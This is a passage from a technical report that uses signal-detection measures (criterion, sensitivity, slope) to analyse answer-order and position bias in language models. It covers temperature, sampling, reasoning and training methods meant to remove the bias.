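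The effect of swapping the answer words is closer to the order effects in multiple-choice questions. The swap moved the criterion by 0.78 on average and d' by 0.16. In an extreme case, the base version of OLMo 2 answered "AI" for 89% of the short chat messages with one order and for none with the other.

So the pushes acted mainly on the criterion, but this is weaker support for a constant shift than it may seem, because Laubrock's d' depends only on how the log-odds rank the texts. A push that doubled every text's log-odds would double the slope and leave d' unchanged. Most of the models were also poor at the task, with d' between −0.5 and 0.5, averaged over the answer orders, in 26 of the 36 combinations of model version and text set. A push that reshuffled a nearly random ranking would hardly change d'. The measure can still detect improvement, since placing 16 labelled examples before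 each text raised d' reliably in 8 of 11 conditions with the chat messages.

The log-odds provide a stricter check, because a constant shift would change them by the same amount for every text. The shift was nearly constant in the base models. Between the 20% and 80% statements, their log-odds shifted by an average of 0.18 to 1.40, with a standard deviation across texts of only 0.08 to 0.33. An ideal observer who treated the stated share as a prior would shift every text's log-odds by ln 16, or 2.77. In the post-trained version of Gemma 3 12B, the average shift was 10.93 and the standard deviation 2.34, even though d' changed by only 0.10. A criterion shift therefore describes the base models well, but in the post-trained model the stated share affected some texts much more than others.

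Two more studies from 2026 changed other biases. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) studied models' willingness to refuse requests. They gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). They counted an unsafe request as the signal and a refusal as the "yes" response. The criterion averaged 0.302 under prompts to refuse unsafe requests and 0.553 under prompts to answer directly, and it was lower under the refusal prompts in all 13 models.

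The kind of prompt explained 28.6% of the variation in the criterion not explained by other factors, compared with 8.0% for d'. These percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because the same sampling errors in the hit and false-alarm rates make d' twice as noisy as c. In terms of the z-scores of the two rates, going from "answer" to "refuse" prompts raised both by about 0.25. Sensitivity was 2.46 under "answer" prompts and 2.25 under prompts to rely on evidence, a difference equivalent to moving the two z-scores about 0.1 each in opposite directions. The kind of prompt therefore affected the criterion more than sensitivity, but its effect on sensitivity was not negligible.

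Dong and colleagues studied readiness to act using FlipAct, a test that describes situations such as a very dry room and asks whether using a particular tool would be wise. A rule scores the evidence for each question from −3 to 3. They found a direction in a model's activations that separated its "Yes" answers from its "No" answers. Adding this direction while the model ran made "Yes" more likely. They then trained the original model to reproduce the resulting answers without the added direction. For comparison, they also trained the original model on the correct answers. The table shows the slope and crossing point on questions not used for training.

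| Model | Slope: original / pushed / trained on answers | Crossing point: original / pushed / trained on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 / 0.55 / 1.09 | 2.33 / −2.11 / −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 / 0.73 / 1.22 | 1.88 / 0.86 / 0.18 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 / 0.35 / 1.56 | 2.17 / 0.30 / −0.41 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.59 / 0.42 / 1.16 | 3.47 / 0.19 / 0.08 |

The push moved the crossing point a long way without significantly changing the slope, whereas training on the correct answers changed both. For Qwen3.5-9B and gemma-3-12b, Dong and colleagues could rule out a change in slope larger than 0.12 in either direction. The results were inconclusive for the other two models, including Mistral-24B, whose slope fell by 0.17 with an error of 0.10.

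They also chose the strength of the push that moved the crossing point as far as possible while keeping slope and d' close to their original values. The experiment therefore shows that the criterion can move alone, but not that it usually does. Still, of the biases in these studies, this one is the most like a letter preference. Most of the shift changed sign when they reworded the question so that "No" meant "act", so the training had largely produced a preference for the word "Yes".

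Some attempts to shift the criterion barely move it. Cacioli instructed two models to answer conservatively, which moved the criterion by at most 0.11 and lowered sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. The models also refused to answer 8–11% of the questions. An experimenter who saw only the drop in sensitivity might conclude that sensitivity and the criterion can't be separated, when the instruction had only disrupted the task.

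None of these studies tried to shift a preference for an answer letter, but an experimenter could easily adapt Laubrock's design to do so. The experimenter would tell the model that A is correct for 20% or 80% of the questions, and run every question in both option orders under each statement. An ideal observer would lower b by ln 4, or 1.39, under the first statement and raise it by the same amount under the second. The experimenter would then check whether the slope stays the same as b changes.

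### Biases that change with the items

Even if a push leaves the slope unchanged, the bias can vary from item to item and even change direction. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B choose the better of two wall colours for a child's room, or the stronger of two job candidates. They grouped the options into four quality tiers and paired options from the same tier. They also picked colour pairs where the model had no consistent preference, so the choices depended mostly on order.

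All three models favoured the first option in the best tier and the second in the worst, but they switched at different tiers. With colours, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first option in the top two tiers, Claude 3 Haiku in the top one and Llama 3 8B in the top three. These are old models, and each tier of colours contributed a single pair per model, but the same reversal appeared with the job candidates.

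This kind of reversal can make a biased observer look unbiased. If the example observer's bias is 2 on half the items and −2 on the other half, the two order-specific curves coincide, so the experimenter sees no preference for A or B.

But both are the flattened curve that permutation averaging produces, so the experimenter would report that the model is unbiased and has poor sensitivity. The experimenter could see the mistake in the half-gaps, which would cluster around 2 and −2 instead of 0.

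A reversal with quality can also come from a difference in sensitivity between the two places. Let u₁ and u₂ be the qualities of the first and second options, measured from some reference level, and suppose that the model gives the first option more weight:

log-odds of choosing the first = 1.2u₁ − 0.8u₂

When both options have a quality of 5, the log-odds of choosing the first are 2, so the model usually chooses it. When both have a quality of −5, the log-odds are −2 and the model usually chooses the second. If q is the pair's average quality and d is the target's advantage over its rival, the log-odds of choosing the target are d + 0.4q when it is first and d − 0.4q when it is second. At any fixed q, plotting these log-odds against d gives two parallel lines with a slope of 1, as a shifted criterion would, even though the model is 1.5 times as sensitive to the first option's quality as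 to the second's.

Holding the rival constant and varying only the target would reveal the difference, because the slopes would then be 1.2 and 0.8. Yin and colleagues similarly suggest that a model compares each option with an implicit reference point, which inflates good options and penalises poor ones. They did not test this account, and they note that it does not easily explain their results with three options, where GPT-4o-mini always picked the middle colour in one of the lower tiers.

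The bias can also depend on the question. In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) had Jev, the specialised model that returns probabilities over listed answers, compare pairs of survey responses in both orders. In the first study, Jev judged which of two people knew more about how interest rates are determined, and it leaned toward the second response by 3.6 percentage points. In the second, it judged which of two people sounded less certain about what would happen if the United States did not raise its debt ceiling, and it leaned toward the first response by only 0.3 points.

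Yet the order changed the winner about as often in the second study (8.5% of pairs) as in the first (8.8%). A constant shift close to zero would change almost no answers. Random variation cannot explain so many changes, because Jev picked the same winner in 98.6% of the 493 requests that Denney and DiGiuseppe sent twice. In the second study, then, Jev must have favored the option shown first in some pairs and the option shown second in others. These effects nearly cancelled in the average, so an experimenter who measured only the average bias would have found nothing to correct.

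The first study also provides a rough test of whether the gap is constant. If it is, the pull toward one place should be strongest when Jev is least certain, because the logistic curve is steepest there. A small constant shift changes the probability of the chosen response, p, by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). The table uses the midpoint of each band as p and scales the prediction to match the pull in the first band.

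| Probability of the chosen response | Observed pull toward the second response | Pull under a constant shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.70 | 7.2 points | 7.2 points |
| 0.70–0.85 | 2.6 points | 5.2 points |
| 0.85–0.95 | 0.8 points | 2.7 points |

The observed pull fades much faster than it would under a constant shift. This fading also rules out biased guessing as the main cause, because biased guessing would keep the gap in probability the same throughout. The pattern looks more like indecision or a bias that acts mostly on close pairs. The bias was small in practice, and quality scores estimated separately from the two orders correlated at 0.98.

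*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that position bias changes choices mainly when the two options have similar utility. Khan and colleagues cite an earlier conjecture by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka that order matters when a model is uncertain among its top few answers. This pattern alone doesn't show whether the bias is constant or variable, because even a constant shift overturns only small advantages. The economic study also maps the bias separately for options with different means and variances, a check that can distinguish the two.

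For the same reason, the share of answers that change with the order is a poor measure of bias. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) tested whether models favour their own texts. Order decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices when the pair included one of its own product descriptions, but only 26% when the description came from another model. The bias may have been stronger for its own texts, or the options in those pairs may have been closer in quality. Llama chose its own descriptions 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time in pairs where order made no difference. Comparing the raw percentages would have suggested that Llama disliked its own writing.

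When the bias varies in these ways, a single letter prior or a single b in the joint model cannot remove it, so the experimenter has to go back to averaging each item's log-odds over both orders.

### Why temperature is not a criterion

For a one-letter answer, sampling at temperature T changes the slope from a to a/T and the bias from b to b/T. Raising the temperature therefore makes a biased model's answers less lopsided, but this is not equivalent to moving the criterion, because the slope shrinks too.

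Changing the temperature T changes the slope but keeps the points of subjective equality at −b/a and b/a, because dividing log-odds of zero by T still gives zero. A criterion shift moves these points without changing the slope. The table shows the example observer at several temperatures.

| Temperature | Slope | Bias in log-odds | Points of subjective equality | "A" answers between equal options | Target chosen at d = 1, both orders averaged |
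|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | Very steep | Very large | −2 and 2 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | −2 and 2 | 98.2% | 55.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 and 2 | 88.1% | 61.1% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −2 and 2 | 73.1% | 59.8% |

The last column explains a seemingly odd result in *Fragile Preferences*. At a temperature of 0, the models picked the same position at least 98% of the time in all twelve combinations of model and colour tier. Averaging over the orders therefore gave each colour about half the choices, and the models looked indifferent. At a temperature of 1, Yin and colleagues found a significant preference for one of the colours in eight of the twelve combinations. The higher temperature made the answers variable enough for a weak preference to show, but it did not correct the bias. Similarly, the example observer's preference for the better option does not show at temperatures near 0 and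 reaches 61.1% at 1.

Training can have a similar effect on the scale of the log-odds. In Laubrock's study, the log-odds of texts of the same kind had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 after post-training. A model with generally larger log-odds will have a larger b even if its bias is no stronger relative to the evidence. The ratio b/a is therefore the safer measure for comparing models, because rescaling the log-odds doesn't change it.

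In Cacioli's 168,000 trials, temperature changed both sensitivity and criterion, but Cacioli defined both terms differently from this report. Three models wrote short answers to 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures. A trial counted as signal if the model's own answer was correct and as noise if it was wrong. The evidence was the average log probability of the tokens in that answer. Sensitivity therefore measured how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, and the criterion was a threshold on that confidence, not a preference for one response over another.

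With this definition, temperature changes the trials themselves, because it changes what the model writes. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 lowered the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3 on one set of questions from 59.2% to 33.6%, but raised the area under its ROC curve from 0.751 to 0.857 and moved its criterion from −2.51 to −1.43. The model had not learned anything, and a likely reason for the better separation is that a high temperature makes it write more improbable answers, which are usually wrong and easy to recognise by their low probability.

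This complication does not arise when the answer is a single letter and the experimenter can read the logits. The experimenter can then use the log-odds at a temperature of 1 to calculate how often the model would choose each letter at any other temperature, without running the items again.

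## Models that reason first and models that hide their probabilities

Calculating choice rates from log-odds requires a model that answers with a single letter and a provider that reveals the letter's probability, and not all providers do. According to *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing models' outputs, OpenAI, Google's Gemini and some hosted open models provide token probabilities, but the routing service OpenRouter passes them on only for OpenAI's models. If a model reasons at length before it answers, the probability of the final letter no longer measures how strongly the model leans toward an option.

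### The final letter depends on one piece of reasoning

Suppose a model reads a question x, writes some reasoning z and then gives answer a. The probability attached to the answer is π(a | x, z), the probability given that particular reasoning. A second run would produce different reasoning and perhaps a different answer. A psychometric curve needs the average over everything the model might have written, which the experimenter can estimate from K independent runs:

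P(a | x) ≈ (1/K) Σ π(a | x, z_k)

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) builds on this average and points out that an answer can be probable because many lines of reasoning lead to it, even if no single line is likely.

Once a model has settled on an answer in its reasoning, the letter that follows is almost certain. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested this on 200 visual mathematics questions. The model reasoned and answered, then did both again with its earlier text still in view. After one round, the log probability of the answer rose almost to zero, meaning near-complete confidence. Asking again in the same conversation therefore doesn't give a second independent sample, so each run has to start from a fresh prompt.

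Runs within one option order should be combined by averaging probabilities, not log-odds, although averaging log-odds was the right way to combine the two orders under a shifted criterion earlier. Suppose the example observer at d = 1 chooses the target after reasoning in 95.3% of runs when the target is A and 26.9% when it is B, and that the chosen letter has a probability of 99.9% after each run. Averaging the log-odds over runs gives 6.25 and −3.19 for the two orders, so the experimenter would infer evidence of 1.53 and a bias of 4.72. Averaging the probabilities first gives log-odds very close to the correct values of 3 and −1, which correspond to evidence of 1 and a bias of 2.

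The final probability is so close to 0 or 1 that reading it adds little to counting the answers. A reasoning model with visible probabilities therefore needs much the same treatment as a model with hidden ones.

### How many samples, and of which items

If a model chooses the target in a share p of n independent runs, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). A small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, so the standard error of the log-odds is

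1/√(np(1 − p))

With 100 samples, this is 0.2 at p = 0.5 and 0.7 at p = 0.98. Reducing the second figure to 0.2 would take nearly 1,300 samples. The table applies the formula to the example observer, with 100 samples in each order.

| Evidence d | Error when the target is A | Error when the target is B | Error of the evidence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
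| 2 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.0 |

The last row flatters the method, because most of the samples with the target at A would again give infinite log-odds.

Some purposes need far fewer samples. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimates hidden token probabilities from up to 16 draws per text, which was enough because its test needs only their approximate ranking. A log-odds estimate from 16 draws has a standard error of at least 0.5.

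For a curve, it is better not to calculate log-odds item by item. Buchanan and Foster, in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, fitted the choices of five commercial models by maximising the binomial log-likelihood

Σ [Y_j log p_j + (n_j − Y_j) log(1 − p_j)]

where Y_j is the number of "A" answers among the n_j valid answers to item j, and p_j is the probability that the curve predicts. An item with 100 identical answers causes no difficulty here. As printed, though, their formula for p_j has no position term, even though each item appears in both orders. A fit without one would understate the slope of a strongly biased model, for the reasons given in the section on averaging. The formula they use for planning samples does include the term.

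Buchanan and Foster recommend sampling in two waves. The first covers a broad range of items, and the second puts more repetitions on items near indifference, where each answer is most informative about the log-odds. But items exactly at indifference give no information about the slope, which has to be estimated from items some distance apart. Suppose the true slope is 1 and the experimenter splits 1,000 samples between two items whose log-odds are equally far on either side of zero. The standard error of the slope is 0.13 for log-odds of ±0.5, 0.07 for ±1, 0.05 for ±2.4 and 0.11 for ±6. The best items for estimating the slope are therefore ones where the model chooses the target about 8% and 92% of the time. The example observer reaches 92% at d = 0.4 when the target is A, but not until d = 4.4 when the target is B.

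It also helps to use more items rather than sample each item more times. If items at one level of evidence deviate from the line with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds and the choices are near 50%, then 100 samples of each of 10 items estimate the level's mean log-odds with a standard error of 0.32. The same 1,000 samples spread over 100 items reduce the standard error to 0.12. The fit then needs a term for the variation between items, since pooling unequal items flattens the slope.

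Sampling a model's answers to identical options is a risky way to measure its bias. In Buchanan and Foster's data, several commercial models chose one letter nearly every time when both options were the same, so their answers give only a lower limit on the bias. Identical options can also give a much larger estimate than different options do. In the open model Qwen3-14B, the logits of the two letters differed by at least 7.6 on average when the options were identical, but the bias estimated from pairs of different options was only 1.4.

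Sampling settings matter too. Under top-p sampling, the model draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the example observer would never answer B at d = 1 when the target is A, because A alone has a probability of 95.3%. Buchanan and Foster therefore set the threshold to 1.

### Whether reasoning reduces the bias

Buchanan and Foster asked four open models to choose between two investment portfolios, first directly and then after explaining their reasoning. In the table, the slope is the change in log-odds per percentage point of expected return, after adjusting for risk. The ratio b/a is how much better the disfavoured option must be, in the same percentage points, for the model to choose both options equally often.

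| Model | Bias b: direct / reasoning | Slope a: direct / reasoning | b/a: direct / reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 / 2.63 | 0.039 / 0.182 | 4.5 / 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 / 1.52 | 0.098 / 0.237 | 3.9 / 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 / 2.13 | 0.249 / 0.260 | 2.9 / 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.30 / −1.14 | 0.311 / 0.608 | 1.0 / −1.9 |

Reasoning made all four slopes steeper, but the bias grew faster, and in Qwen3 8B the bias changed direction. If Buchanan and Foster read the log-odds after only one piece of reasoning per item, some of the growth in b/a could be an artefact like the one in the worked example, where the ratio rose from 2 to 3.1. Such an artefact could not explain the reversal in Qwen3 8B.

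Other evidence suggests that reasoning makes models less sensitive to position. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, who developed the training method mentioned as a rival to PriDe, found that agreement between option orders rose on all seven of their benchmarks when the same Llama model reasoned before answering. On MT-Bench, where the model judges two responses, agreement rose from 25.2% to 68.2%. Part of that gain may come from direct answers that named neither response. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* reports that reasoning makes DeepSeek models' performance vary less with the position of the relevant document among several, though this is the position of evidence rather than of an answer option.

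The type of question may explain the disagreement. Reasoning about a factual question can produce evidence that outweighs the bias. A choice between a safer and a more profitable portfolio has no correct answer, so the model's reasoning may only justify the option it already favored.

Two experiments that interrupt the reasoning support this account in part. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) forced an answer at every step of the reasoning. In about half of the multiple-choice items, the answer never changed from the one the model gave without reasoning. If a preference for a letter produced that first answer, the reasoning did not correct it. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) follows matched pairs of prompts that an unbiased model would answer alike. As the reasoning went on, the gap between the two probabilities grew toward its maximum in pairs that ended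 in different answers and stayed near zero in pairs that ended in the same answer. The study concludes that reasoning mainly strengthens the model's confidence in whichever answer it is leaning toward, and so amplifies any bias. Its pairs test social bias, but two answer orders of the same question could diverge in the same way.

Interrupting the reasoning is also a better way to test whether its length affects position bias than comparing short and long answers. Models tend to write more about hard questions, which often have close options, and a constant bias changes more choices when the options are close. Position bias could therefore appear to grow with the length of the reasoning even if the reasoning had no effect on it. Forcing an answer at several points in the same text, in both option orders, avoids this problem by holding the question constant.

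### When the first token is not the answer

An experimenter can avoid reasoning by reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the very start of the reply, but the model may not start with its answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. The model may open with other words, as in "I believe the answer is A", so that the letters have little probability as first tokens. Or it may open with a letter that isn't an answer, as in "A possible answer could be C". The second error matters more here because it looks exactly like a preference for A. If a model gives each letter 30% as an answer and another 10% to "A" as an article, the measured log-odds favour A by 0.29 even though the model has no bias.

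The mismatch was large in early chat models. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that Llama2-7b-Chat's first token and written answer disagreed on 51.4% of MMLU questions, with accuracy of 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by written answer. When the prompt used "Answer: C" to show the required format, the first-token answer was C about 85% of the time, while the written answers were spread more evenly. The size of the gap depended heavily on the model. *Look at the Text* (2024) found a gap of 20.6 points for Gemma-7b-Inst (30.2% against 50.8%) but only 0.4 for Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2.

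Newer models mostly answer with one of the letters. In Buchanan and Foster's tests from June 2026, five of seven open models put over 99% of their probability on the letters. Llama 3.1 70B put 76% on them, or 67% when the prompt was worded slightly differently, despite *prefilling*. In this usual remedy, the experimenter writes the opening of the model's reply (here "I choose Option") so that a letter should come next.

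To check for a mismatch, the experimenter can add up the probability on the letters for every item and then have the model write out its answers to a sample of items in both orders. If the written answers are random draws, some will differ from the more probable letter by chance. For the example observer, this happens 11.9% of the time when the options are equal. Disagreement above the expected rate is a warning sign, particularly if it follows a pattern. If it favours one letter, the first-token probabilities give the wrong bias, and if it varies with the strength of the evidence, they give the wrong slope.

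### Training for the same answer in every order

Developers can also train the preference out of the model instead of correcting its answers. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that earn above-average reward. It does little to correct the most biased cases. If a judge always names response A, its answers to a given prompt are either all right or all wrong, so they all earn the same reward. None is above average, so the prompt doesn't change the model.

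Zheng, Yuan and colleagues compare answers across orders instead. Their permutation-aware GRPO shows the model each pair of responses to be judged in both orders, and each four-option question in five orders (the four cyclic orders and one reversal). The model answers eight times per order. Each answer earns 1 point if correct and loses 1 if not, with small adjustments for length and format. It gains another point if it is consistent and loses one if it isn't. In judging, an answer is consistent if its counterpart in the other order picks the same response. With four options, it has to match the most common choice among all 40 answers. The method averages the reward over all the orders together. For the judge that always names A, the eight correct answers now score above the average and the eight wrong ones below it, so the training pushes the model to use the content.

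The table shows how often, in per cent, Llama 3.1 8B chose the same option when the options were reordered. For four options, the figure is the average share of the 24 orders in which the model made its most common choice.

| Benchmark | Untrained: direct / reasoning | Ordinary GRPO | Permutation-aware: direct / reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 25.2 / 68.2 | 80.6 | 85.5 / 88.0 |
| JudgeBench | 34.8 / 48.5 | 56.1 | 54.5 / 58.3 |
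| GPQA | 40.0 / 53.9 | 55.6 | 54.1 / 57.2 |
| TinyMMLU | 68.9 / 74.3 | 77.9 | 77.9 / 81.9 |

The paper's main comparison is between the untrained model's direct answers and the trained model's answers after reasoning, so the measured gain from training includes some of the effect of reasoning. Ordinary GRPO on the same reordered questions achieves most of the improvement. Comparing the orders adds between 1.6 and 7.4 points on these benchmarks. It also raises accuracy on all four, most on JudgeBench, from 48.2% to 57.1%.

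The training did not remove every form of the preference. In its normal lists, A always comes first, so the letter bias and the position bias only have to sum to zero, as −1.5 and 1.5 do. When Zheng, Yuan and colleagues changed only the letters or only the places on PreferenceBench, another judging benchmark, agreement was 62.8% and 66.9% respectively, compared with 87.2% for the kind of reordering used in training. Accuracy also fell, so the unfamiliar lists may have caused some of the lower agreement.

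A curve fitted after such training describes a different observer. Rewarding correct answers can teach the model to use the evidence better, and rewarding consistency can make it more decisive without better use of the evidence. Either change would steepen the slope. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues measured agreement at temperature 0. That measure cannot distinguish a steeper slope from a smaller bias, because the example observer's answers to an item agree whenever the evidence exceeds b/a, and halving b lowers this threshold as much as doubling a does.

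Buchanan and Foster measured the slope before and after training Llama 3.1 8B to give equal logits to identical options and opposite log-odds to swapped ones, and to follow a chosen attitude to risk. In one version, the bias fell from 0.17 to −0.004 while the slope rose about 26-fold, from 0.039 to 1.001. The new slope matched the target they had set, and targets of 2 and 4 produced slopes of 2.003 and 3.991. All three trained models treated identical options almost equally.
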